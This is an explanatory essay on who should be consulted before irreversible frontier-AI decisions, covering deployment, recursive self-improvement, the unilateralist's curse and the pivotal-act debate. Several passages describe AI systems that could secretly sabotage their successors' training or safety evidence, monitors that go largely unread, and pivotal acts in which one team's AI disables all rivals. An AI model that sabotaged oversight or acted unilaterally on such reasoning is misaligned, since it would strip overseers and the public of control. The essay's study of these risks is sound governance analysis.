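# What outside input should a small team seek before an irreversible AI decision?

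## What makes an AI decision irreversible, and what outsiders can add

A small number of people at a few companies decide when to put the most capable AI systems into use, how much freedom to give them, and how to build the next ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), an Apollo Research report, lists who has the final say on consequential steps: chief executives, chief scientists, the officers responsible for a company's safety policy, and safety committees. These decisions affect millions of people who had no part in them. Most mistakes at this level are survivable because the company can notice and correct them. A few steps can't be reversed, so before taking one the team has to decide whom to consult and how much power to give those people.

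An irreversible decision is one whose main effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost. Irreversibility is a matter of degree. Retraining a flawed model takes money and some weeks. Withdrawing a service that hospitals and banks have built into their work costs much more, and the cost grows the longer the service runs, so a decision can become irreversible well after the team made it. Some effects cannot be reversed at any price. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that older high-risk industries improved by learning from their accidents, which is not possible when a harm is permanent or worldwide. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it before the point of no return.

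### Deployment

Deploying a model means putting it to use, whether inside the company, through a controlled service, or by publishing its weights (the learned numbers that make it work).

With a controlled, or hosted, service, the weights stay on the company's computers and customers send in requests, so the company can shut the model off. In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released Fable 5, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says the order covered all access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's two newest models. Either way, access ended when the government demanded it. But shutting off a model does not undo what people have already done with it. Fable 5's predecessor,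 Mythos, had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and written working exploits for them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anyone who had saved such an exploit would still have it after a shutdown, and it would work until somebody patched the flaw.

Publishing a model's weights, by contrast, lets anyone copy them, run them on their own machines and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The company can delete its own copy and post a corrected version, but it cannot reach the copies that other people hold. The release becomes irreversible when someone who means to keep the file first downloads it, which happens almost at once for a prominent model.

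Deployment inside the company can be irreversible in two ways, even though the company doesn't release the model. A thief can take the weights, which puts the company in about the same position as publishing them. The model can also do damage that nobody sees. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) considers AI systems that work throughout an AI developer and could tamper with the training of their successors, or with the evidence that people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally mean unnoticed sabotage. The company could undo the damage if it knew about it.

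### Recursive self-improvement

That worry grows with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, each better at doing so than the last. Some companies apply the term to any AI contribution to improving a model, and others only to a fully autonomous loop, as the Associated Press explained in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). For years, developers have used one generation of models to write code for the next, which counts as recursive self-improvement under the looser definition.

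The most detailed account from inside a company is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which appeared in June 2026. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate the real gain in productivity. Its experiments say more about research ability:

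- Claude received code that trains a small AI model and had to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 the best Claude model achieved a speedup of about 3 times, and in April 2026 about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.
- A group of Claude agents worked on an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and for about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.
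- Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models for a better next step. A Claude judge preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

So in the spring of 2026, the main thing the models lacked was judgment about which problems were worth working on. Anthropic describes three possible futures. Progress may stall, which it thinks unlikely. AI may do most of the work while people continue to set the direction and judge the results. Or AI systems may build their successors on their own. Current models occasionally pursue goals their developers did not intend, and in the third case such faults could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

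In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa replied that AI-written code shows a helpful tool rather than "a great leap". The magazine also noted that the warning came days after Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's motives may well be mixed, but later figures support its reading. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share of the company's AI research and development led by Claude rose steeply, from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. "Led" here means doing most of a task from start to finish on a general instruction, under human supervision, so this is still some way from a closed loop.

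It is harder to say exactly what becomes irreversible, and when. A company can delete a bad model, but it loses that remedy when it can no longer tell that the model is bad, because the systems that would detect the fault share it. This happens gradually, as people check less of what AI systems do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The last clear decision point comes when a company lets AI systems train and approve a successor with no person able to refuse. Loss of control might follow much later, or without anyone noticing. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers such a loss irreversible where the AI is more powerful than people, and therefore doubts that developers can rely on trial and error.

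### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is a single action, usually by one team with advanced AI, meant to change the world's course decisively, for instance by stopping all rival projects. Nobody has carried one out, and people have long disagreed about whether anyone should. The act is irreversible whether or not it succeeds. Success removes choices that other people had, including the choice to stop the team. Even if the act fails, rivals will know that someone tried to decide their future by force or surprise, and they will arm themselves in response. The point of no return is therefore the first move that others can detect, which may come well before the act has any effect.

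Hastings-Woodhouse imagines an AI project run by the US government and wants its leaders to plan early how they would use a decisive advantage. The plan would have to avoid violence, leave adversaries their sovereignty and provoke no retaliation. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that no such plan may exist and says the project should then turn to diplomacy.

### What outsiders can give, and what for

Outside input is information, advice, consent or a veto from people who do not belong to or answer to the deciding team. Whom they answer to matters more than which organization they belong to. A company's board can be outside a team of executives, while a consultant whose next contract depends on those executives hardly is.

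Outsiders can hold four levels of authority, and company rules already contain examples of each. At the lowest level, the team only informs them. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, approve the company's periodic risk report and then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The recipients may object, but the company need not act on the objection at that stage. At the next level, outsiders give advice, which the team may ignore. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, the company "may solicit" expert opinions on whether a proposed deployment is safe.

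A step that requires consent cannot go ahead until someone approves it, while a step subject to a veto goes ahead unless someone objects. The two can look alike on paper, but they lead to opposite results when the outsider is slow, absent or undecided. Anthropic needs the explicit approval of its board and the Trust when its case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals create much the same risk anyway. A veto can also come too late. OpenAI's board may reverse a decision by the company's leadership, which is a real power over a hosted service but would be useless once the company had published a model's weights. Rosenbacke and colleagues judge that at most AI laboratories today an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

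One reason a team may want outside input is that it lacks knowledge. OpenAI admits that it cannot fully study the risk of AI-assisted nuclear weapons because much of the relevant expertise is classified. Only people with access to that classified information can supply what is missing.

Another reason to consult outsiders is bias, because a team can have all the facts and still misjudge them after years of work on a project from which it stands to gain. When several teams could each take the same step alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Anthropic's rules for choosing external reviewers mainly guard against bias. They exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company, and also organisations that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue and reputation.

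Outside input can also add legitimacy, because people who bear a risk have a claim to a say in whether someone imposes it on them. That claim would hold even if the team were well informed and unbiased. OpenAI accepts a version of it in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which says that representative government, not private companies acting alone, should decide how society manages the most serious AI risks. Anthropic wants people outside AI companies to take part in deliberation about recursive self-improvement.

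Outside input can correct a team's mistakes or give it permission to act, and it can do one without the other. A weapons scientist can correct a mistake about uranium without giving anyone the public's permission, and a legislature can authorise a step while missing the engineering flaw in it. The two purposes also require different levels of authority. A team can learn a missing fact from an adviser it is free to ignore, but it isn't really asking for permission if it is free to ignore a refusal.

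### Who decides today

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks that set out how each will handle catastrophic risks and who will make the decisions. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%.

The companies did fairly well at describing how they reach a go or no-go decision, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. Scores were much lower for having people who can challenge management, where seven companies got 10% or less, and for having an executive in charge of risk, where eight got zero. Only G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, had a formal management committee for risk. In most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion without enough challenge from the board. None of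 the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. These findings cover written commitments, and a company's actual practice may be better or worse.

Anthropic now lets external reviewers of its risk reports publish anything except confidential details. In April 2026, it also gave the Trust the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision in ordinary cases.

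Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the leadership can approve or reject. In July the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, urged OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group. In August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had watched for catastrophic risks, and passed the team's duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). However, OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general require its directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) explains.

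Google DeepMind's decision-making is the least clear of the three. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body there, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Outside reviewers examined the company's written argument that its models were incapable of scheming against their developers. They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that they could not tell whether the company had used the argument in deciding to deploy its Gemini 2.5 model or had meant it only as research.

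People still make the consequential go or no-go decisions at all of these companies. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the companies may soon start to delegate some of these decisions to AI agents, including whether to deploy a model or weaken the oversight of other agents.

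## Why well-meaning teams act too often: the unilateralist's curse

If several teams can each take the same risky AI step on their own, harmful steps will happen too often, even if every team is honest, well informed and interested only in the common good. Only one team has to act, and it will tend to be the one that has overestimated the benefits the most. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses a simple model to show how strong this effect can be.

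### The model

Suppose each of N actors can take some step alone. The step's true value to the world, V∗, is positive if the step does more good than harm. Nobody knows V∗, so each actor estimates it and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals V∗ plus a random error. The errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x.

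If the step is harmful, so that V∗ is below zero, an actor takes it only by mistake, when the error is large enough to push the estimate above zero. The error has to be larger than −V∗, and the probability of that is

p = 1 − F(−V∗)

The world escapes the harm only if all N actors avoid the mistake. Each avoids it with probability 1 − p, so the probability that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

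For example, let V∗ be −1 and let the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. F(1) is about 0.84, so p, the risk with one actor, is about 16%. The risk rises to 29% with two actors, about 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten, even though each actor's judgment is as good as the single actor's.

The risk grows with the size of the group because the highest estimate decides. On average, the highest of five such estimates is 1.16 above the truth, so the most optimistic of the five will tend to think this harmful step slightly worthwhile. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder has often overestimated what the item was worth. If the group went by its average estimate instead, adding members would make that estimate more accurate.

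Groups rarely miss good steps. If V∗ is +1, five actors who are each free to act will miss the opportunity only if all five wrongly judge it harmful, which happens about once in 10,000 times. So the group leans towards action even though none of its members does. Selfishness and optimism would make this worse, but the curse occurs without them. It also applies in a milder form to reversible steps, where people waste effort undoing mistakes.

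Bostrom and his co-authors offer some historical cases. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia, saying they "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a uranium chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German nuclear threat. A more recent possible case is the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. In *Horsepox synthesis* (2018), Gregory Lewis asked whether one team had gone ahead with work that most scientists would have left alone. These cases illustrate the model but don't really test it, since nobody knows how many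 others considered the same step and held back.

Publishing an AI model's weights fits the pattern closely. If five companies have similar models and four keep the weights private, the fifth can still decide for everyone by releasing its own.

### Votes and vetoes

If the five actors agree to decide by majority vote, a harmful step with V∗ = −1 goes ahead only if at least three of them independently make the same mistake. The probability that it goes ahead falls from 58% to about 3%.

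They could also give each member a veto. That stops the harmful step almost every time, but it also blocks many good ones. If V∗ is +1, each member has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the step harmful, and one such member is enough to block it, so the five block the step 58% of the time. This is the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic member now decides. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can each block a resolution in this way, though national interest surely explains many of their vetoes.

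Between these extremes, the group can choose how many members have to agree:

| Members of the five who must agree | Chance of taking a harmful step (V∗ = −1) | Chance of missing a good step (V∗ = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| One (anyone may act) | 58% | 0.01% |
| Two | 18% | 0.3% |
| Three (majority) | 3% | 3% |
| Four | 0.3% | 18% |
| Five (anyone may veto) | 0.01% | 58% |

Asking four outsiders for their opinions, and combining those opinions sensibly, makes a team less likely to act when it shouldn't and less likely to hold back when it should act. Giving each outsider a veto reduces only the first kind of mistake and makes the second more likely.

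The best rule depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If good and harmful steps are equally common, and taking a harmful step is ten times as bad as missing a good one, then requiring four of the five to agree gives the best results, and unanimity does worse than a simple majority. Unanimity becomes the best rule only when taking a harmful step is about 150 times as bad as missing a good one. Some people would put losing control of AI systems in that range, but few ordinary product releases belong there. The team can also propose a blocked step again later, an advantage the table leaves out.

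### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity". Under this principle, when any member of a group acting for the common good could act or block alone, each should become less willing to act or block alone, by enough to cancel the group's lean towards acting or blocking. They can do this in three ways.

The most direct remedy is to share information and reasoning. If the five actors pooled what they knew and acted on the average of their estimates, they would take the harmful step only about 1.3% of the time. Averaging works better than a majority vote because it also takes into account how strongly each person feels. But sharing takes time, the actors may not know who the others are, and the information may be dangerous to spread. People also often still disagree after hearing all the same facts.

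An actor who cannot talk to the others can discount their own estimate of the step's value. Their decision matters only if nobody else takes the step, and in that case the others have probably looked at it and judged it harmful. The actor should therefore ask what the step is worth given that their own estimate is the highest. Sensible bidders in an auction reason the same way and bid less than they think the item is worth.

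Bostrom and his co-authors calculate how much to discount when true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution. Every actor uses the same threshold T and acts only if their estimate is above it. The best T is the one that maximises

∫ V · f(V) · [1 − (1 − F(V − T))^N] dV

where f(V) says how common steps of value V are, and the square bracket is the chance that at least one of the N estimates is above T. For a single actor the best threshold is 0. It rises to 0.54 for two actors and to 1 for four. With the threshold at 1, the chance that one of four actors takes the harmful step (V∗ = −1) falls from about 50% to 9%. The price is that they miss a good step (V∗ = +1) about 6% of the time, when before they almost never did.

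The calculation assumes that everybody knows how many actors there are and that all of them discount their own judgment. The forum essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* shows a problem with the second assumption. If I expect everyone else to stay silent whatever they think, I learn nothing from their silence, and I should go back to trusting my own judgment. But the others can reason in the same way. In the stable outcome, which the essay takes from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 analysis of juries, each person with a favourable impression acts only some of the time, at random.

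The essay's example has fifteen scientists who could each publish a risky paper, and each judges correctly 75% of the time whether publication would be good. Suppose good and harmful papers are equally likely, and publishing a harmful one is as bad as withholding a good one. If all fifteen follow their own impressions, a harmful paper gets published 99% of the time. If they reason perfectly but can't communicate, each one with a favourable impression publishes about one time in seven, and a harmful paper still gets published 43% of the time. A majority vote would let it through less than 2% of the time. Counting both kinds of mistake, the fifteen perfect reasoners are wrong about 30% of the time, while one scientist picked at random to decide for all of them would be wrong only 25% of the time.

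That helps to explain the third remedy, which is to defer to a group rule. Members may keep their own opinions but follow the rule, or, as Bostrom and colleagues put it, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule as arbitrary as letting only the tallest member decide removes the bias towards action, although the group then depends entirely on that member's judgment. More serious options are to follow existing laws and institutions, or to hold a majority vote among everyone who could take the step. American microbiologists created their own procedure in 1974, when they agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. Where no vote is possible, an actor can imagine one and act only if they expect a majority to approve.

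### Do people discount enough on their own?

Experiments suggest that most people allow too little for the unilateralist's curse, which makes outside input more necessary. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. Participants often acted alone when the step looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them less willing to act. The tendency to act was usually stronger, but fear of blame did reduce excessive action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

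One of these experiments was a game with two boxes. A group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B, and each member has a private clue, of known reliability, about which box holds the prize. *Unilateralist*, a student simulation of the game by Baldava, approximates the players' behaviour from the published data. The clue reliability that players required before insisting on box B hardly changed with group size, from about 76% in a group of three to 77% in a group of forty. The best threshold would have risen from about 75% to 96%. So in a very small group, the average player was about as cautious as they should have been. But players varied a lot, and one bold player is enough to make the group open box B.

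Auction experiments support this. In experiments by Holt and Sherman, tabulated in *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), bidders who had to allow for the winner's curse bid 3.78 on average, when they should have bid about 3.00. They bid 2.03, almost exactly the right amount, when there was nothing to allow for. Companies that bid in US federal auctions seem to do much better, according to a 2003 study cited in *Rational Unilateralists*. Perhaps they learn from experience, since a company that overpays finds out and can bid lower next time. A team making an irreversible decision about AI can't learn from repeated attempts in this way.

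There are only a few leading AI companies, and they know that the stakes are high, so fear of blame may restrain them more than it restrains most people. But this fear is a weak safeguard, because a team that expects a rival to act anyway has less blame to fear.

### Who should have a vote

Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should take part in the group's decision. The simplest answer is everyone who can take the step, because they are usually easy to identify. But that group may exclude people who thought the step was a bad idea and so never acquired the means to take it. A researcher who considers advanced AI too dangerous to build is unlikely to be running an AI company, so a vote among the heads of AI companies would leave out many of the people most likely to vote no.

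A team could give a say to anyone competent to judge, or to everyone the step would affect. If two of three capable actors favour a step that millions of affected people oppose, a two-to-one vote doesn't seem to settle the matter. That is partly a moral claim, separate from accuracy. The blog post *Against Multilateralism* (2019) objects that consulting everyone affected is extremely expensive and discourages action, and that a society with modern technology and trade could not follow such a rule. The objection is surely right for everyday decisions, but it is weaker against a rule that covers only the very few steps nobody can undo.

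A group may also have reason to exclude some actors who are able to act alone. If five countries could each alter the climate, and one of them intends to do so however the vote goes, the other four may reasonably refuse it a vote, because it wants to influence their decision without giving up any of its own freedom. Other AI companies could reasonably exclude a company that joined a common procedure only to monitor its rivals.

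Secrecy makes it harder to include outsiders. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), describes a hypothetical case in which a few experts know how to make HIV spread through the air and are deciding whether to publish. Outsiders can't judge whether the information is too dangerous to release unless they learn it, and telling them all would amount to releasing it. The experts can only imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew. This is a poor substitute for a real vote, because the experts' own judgment is what needs checking. Most AI decisions are easier, because a company can show its test results to a few reviewers without making them public.

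The earlier paper also contains a warning about groups that are already powerful. If each boss in a criminal cartel can wreck it by walking out, the public is better off when the bosses find it hard to cooperate. A rule of deferring to one another would make the cartel stronger. The same could happen if AI companies deferred only to each other.

### When five opinions are worth one

The calculations so far rely on the actors' errors being independent, which is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. People in one company read the same test results, talk to each other every day and often joined because they already agreed. If all five actors make exactly the same error, the chance of a harmful step with V∗ = −1 is 16% whether one of them decides or all five vote. The curse disappears because no one is more optimistic than the rest, but asking all five is no more informative than asking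 one.

Pooling estimates helps much less when people's errors are partly correlated. If the correlation between any two people's errors is one half, pooling five estimates lowers the risk from 16% to about 10%, compared with 1.3% if the errors are independent. Adding more people of the same kind can never lower it below 8%. A single adviser who is as well informed as the team, and whose errors are independent of the team's, lowers it to 8%.

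A shared bias is worse still. Suppose everyone overestimates the value of the step by 1.5 on top of their random errors, perhaps because they all own shares in the company. One person with this bias would approve the harmful step 69% of the time, and a majority vote of five would approve it 83% of the time. Voting makes a group more accurate only if its members are, on average, right more than half the time, and it makes the group less accurate if they are usually wrong.

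The number of people a team consults is a poor measure of how good the consultation is. A commenter on the forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from the same guru, so that an apparently overwhelming majority reflects one person's view. A team that consults ten safety researchers from the same few laboratories may have the same problem. The team learns rather little if they say yes, but it still learns something if they say no, because people with the same leanings have found a reason to stop.

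An adviser needs enough access to be nearly as accurate as the team while still making different mistakes. If the company shows an outsider almost nothing, their errors might be independent of the team's but three times as large. In that case, giving the outsider's estimate the same weight as the team's own raises the risk from 16% to 26%, while the right weighting lowers it slightly, to about 15%. But more access can make an adviser's mistakes less independent, since people who work closely with a team often come to think as it does.

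Outside review can help even when every team keeps its own final decision. The blog post *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* imagines ten organisations that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, each with a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful campaign. The chance that all ten avoid the mistake is about 35%. If critics inside and outside each organisation cut its error rate to 3%, that chance rises to 74%. The 3% is invented for illustration, but even at that rate, at least one organisation would make the mistake about a quarter of the time.

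Another assumption is that the value of a step doesn't depend on who takes it. AI companies often disagree, believing that powerful AI will be safer if they build it first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race between two developers. If a developer trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, then the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to rush. The paper treats this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, although the problem comes from each developer's confidence in itself and would remain if neither made random errors. Discounting their estimates of the technology doesn't fix it. An outsider could help by comparing the two developers' safety work, which neither of them can judge fairly.

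### The case for mavericks

The most common objection to the principle of conformity is that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority. Bostrom and his co-authors raise this objection themselves. In the 2013 version of their paper, they admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they find embarrassing.

Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Many other people had clearance to read the papers and could have leaked them, but presumably most thought it would be wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

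The paper offers three replies. Successful mavericks may be easier to remember than the ones who did damage. The result of Ellsberg's imaginary vote depends on who takes part, and the American public might well have voted for the leak. And the curse may have done some good in the past, because if people in earlier centuries deferred far too much to authority, a tendency to act alone would have brought them closer to the right balance. Removing the curse without also reducing the deference could then make matters worse. The paper suggests that this matters less in science today, where originality wins prizes.

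The reply about Ellsberg works, but it changes the principle. Deferring to one's peers is no longer enough, because they may be the wrong people to ask. Another commenter on the forum essay points out that many of the officials who kept the secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so they were hardly neutral judges of the common good. Employees who hold shares in their AI company are in a similar position when a colleague wants to warn the public about a release.

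Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that it matters in most of life, because institutions already deal with the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later stages of testing are meant to catch them. Entrepreneurs should try ideas that most people think worthless, since a failed company does limited damage. The curse matters where no later check will catch the mistake, and Armstrong names three such areas: small chances of extreme harm, fields with little regulation, and new technologies. He thought that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would fall into all three. Ten years later, AI companies' own safeguards still look weak, judging by the low scores Stelling and colleagues gave their safety frameworks.

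*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that the world needs more people who act alone. It says people are already held back by conformity, loyalty, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. Its examples of people who did great good by defying those around them include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The essay argues that in dangerous fields such as weapons technology, people already understand the harms, and altruists acting alone are a minor part of the problem. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm instead of appealing to the curse.

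That last demand is fair, because a team that hears only "others might disagree" has learned almost nothing about its plan. But the examples of the heroes on the list don't support the kind of unilateral action at issue here. Schindler and Tubman rescued people and imposed no comparable risk on the rest of the world. Petrov refused to help start something irreversible. If Galileo had been wrong about the sun, other astronomers could have corrected him. None of them took a step that would have permanently harmed everyone if their judgment had been mistaken. An AI team that publishes a powerful model or hands research over to AI systems may be taking such a step.

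One commenter's advice is "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," meaning that people should work out their own views without pressure to agree, then let a group decide on the important actions. A team considering an irreversible step should therefore collect each adviser's judgment separately, before the advisers hear what the team or the other advisers think, because hearing those views would make their mistakes no longer independent.

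## Acting for everyone without asking: the dispute over pivotal acts

Some people who work on AI safety think a team could be right to take an irreversible step called a pivotal act without consulting anyone. The act they have in mind is usually shutting down every rival project. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), reserves the term for acts that settle the outcome in humanity's favour or drastically improve the odds. An example is copying fifty researchers' minds into computers that run them 10,000 times faster, which would give them practically unlimited time to solve the alignment problem, though they might still fail. Curing cancer would not count, because dangerous AI research would carry on afterwards.

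The argument for acting alone has four premises:

1. Someone else's AI will probably cause a catastrophe.
2. No government or other institution will prevent it in time.
3. One team with advanced AI can prevent it.
4. Asking for permission would defeat the plan.

The best-known statement of much of this argument is *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things a person can. The AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised the argument the same year and proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*.

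### Is a catastrophe coming anyway?

Yudkowsky expects that two years after one team becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to do it too. The necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, so weaker and weaker groups gain the ability. If the leading teams all hold back, they only gain time, unless progress in hardware and software stops worldwide. He argues that building a weak, safe system doesn't help either, because it won't stop a careless competitor from destroying the world six months later.

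MIRI (2026) still holds that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe, and this applies even to a team that plans to rescue the world from its rivals.

Critch agrees that if the first safe project left the others running, one of them would probably cause a disaster eventually. But he objects to the assumption that the first team has to be the one to stop them.

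### Will institutions act in time?

Critch expects AI companies to develop other startling capabilities before they reach AGI. The companies could demonstrate these to influential people who have no stake in the matter and had not believed such capabilities possible. Those people could then help bring in regulation, so no company would have to do all the work or make all the judgments itself.

Sceptics doubt that governments could manage a ban on AI, because the world has not banned even gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Everybody understands what a plague is, the research isn't very lucrative, and many rules have been proposed. Sceptics argue that AI would be harder to ban because its worst dangers are difficult to see and the commercial rewards are enormous.

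The comparison is fair, but it may understate how governments would react to a threat to themselves. A convincing demonstration that AI could overthrow a government would probably worry officials more than a virus in a laboratory does. Governments can also move quickly, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. But that was one government giving orders to one company on its own territory, which is far easier than stopping the research everywhere.

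Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has also turned to governments. In 2023 it began aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), its governance team has since published a sample treaty to show that a worldwide halt is possible. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) describe an agreement that combines legal bans on dangerous research with several kinds of verification. They believe it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but admit that the political will does not yet exist.

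So the second premise may well be true as a forecast, but it is weaker as a reason for acting alone, because what governments do depends partly on what AI companies show them. A team that plans a pivotal act has good reason to show governments nothing, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

### Could one team do it?

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run AI systems. He offers it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the team's AI would need to be, not as a recommendation, and he denies that any mild pivotal act exists. An AI that can stop every other project is dangerous to run unless its safeguards keep working, like a reactor core. The team would also have to succeed on the first serious attempt.

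Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of pivotal acts, thinks nobody is on course to safely build an AI that could carry one out. He would accept an AI that did so with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks even that is far beyond current techniques. He therefore expects that a team attempting a pivotal act with present methods would probably kill everyone.

If the team did destroy the chips, governments would treat it as an enemy and start rebuilding the chip factories. To stop them, the team would have to defeat their armies, persuade the governments, or replace them, and by then it would more or less be running the world. An AI that could do all this safely may be no easier to build than the fully trustworthy AI that the pivotal act was meant to give people time to build.

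Defenders have suggested gentler acts, such as running the copied researchers. At 10,000 times normal speed, each of them would get about 55 years of thinking time in two days, and nobody would have to destroy anyone's property. But a company that can copy a human mind can probably already build AI that surpasses one, so this option may come too late.

Critch adds that the plan would change the team. It would have to recruit people willing to break into other companies' systems or destroy their equipment. As the team grew and its members knew each other less well, they might start to suspect that colleagues with more conventional opinions were disloyal. Once they had the technology, they would feel pressure to use it before somebody could stop them. The chief executive would also have to worry that an employee willing to attack other companies for the greater good might one day walk out with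 the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the chief executive's own company.

People who doubt the plan would not join or would not stay, so the team would be bad at noticing its own mistakes.

### Would asking defeat the plan?

Defenders of pivotal acts argue that the team has to keep its plan secret, because rivals who heard about it in advance could protect themselves or strike first, and a government that learned of the AI might seize it.

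Critch replies that the intention to carry out a pivotal act does harm long before anyone acts on it. Employees change jobs and talk, so other companies find out that a competitor is prepared to attack them. Those companies become afraid, take more risks to finish first, and may start to plan pivotal acts of their own.

Some defenders answer that Critch lists the drawbacks of aiming for a pivotal act without comparing them with the alternative. If persuading every major government is nearly hopeless, a plan with serious problems could still offer the better chance of survival. One defender put the advantage at several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for rivals' reactions, but gave no evidence for the figure.

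A more moderate position is that nobody should found a company in order to carry out a pivotal act, but a well-meaning team that finds itself able to carry one out should do so. This would give companies less reason to fear each other beforehand. But presumably every team would consider itself well-meaning, and the position relies on each team to judge correctly whether its own AI is safe, which leaves it exposed to the unilateralist's curse.

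The need for secrecy is also a weaker reason not to consult outsiders than it seems. Police don't warn suspects of a raid, but a legislature has already decided what the police may do and who must sign the warrant. An AI team could likewise keep the details of an operation secret but ask outsiders, long before, whether anyone should be allowed to carry out such operations at all.

### Pivotal outcomes without a pivotal act

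Critch wants humanity to change course, but not through the act of a single team. A pivotal outcome is a change large enough to put the world on a safer path. A pivotal process reaches that outcome through the combined work of many people and institutions.

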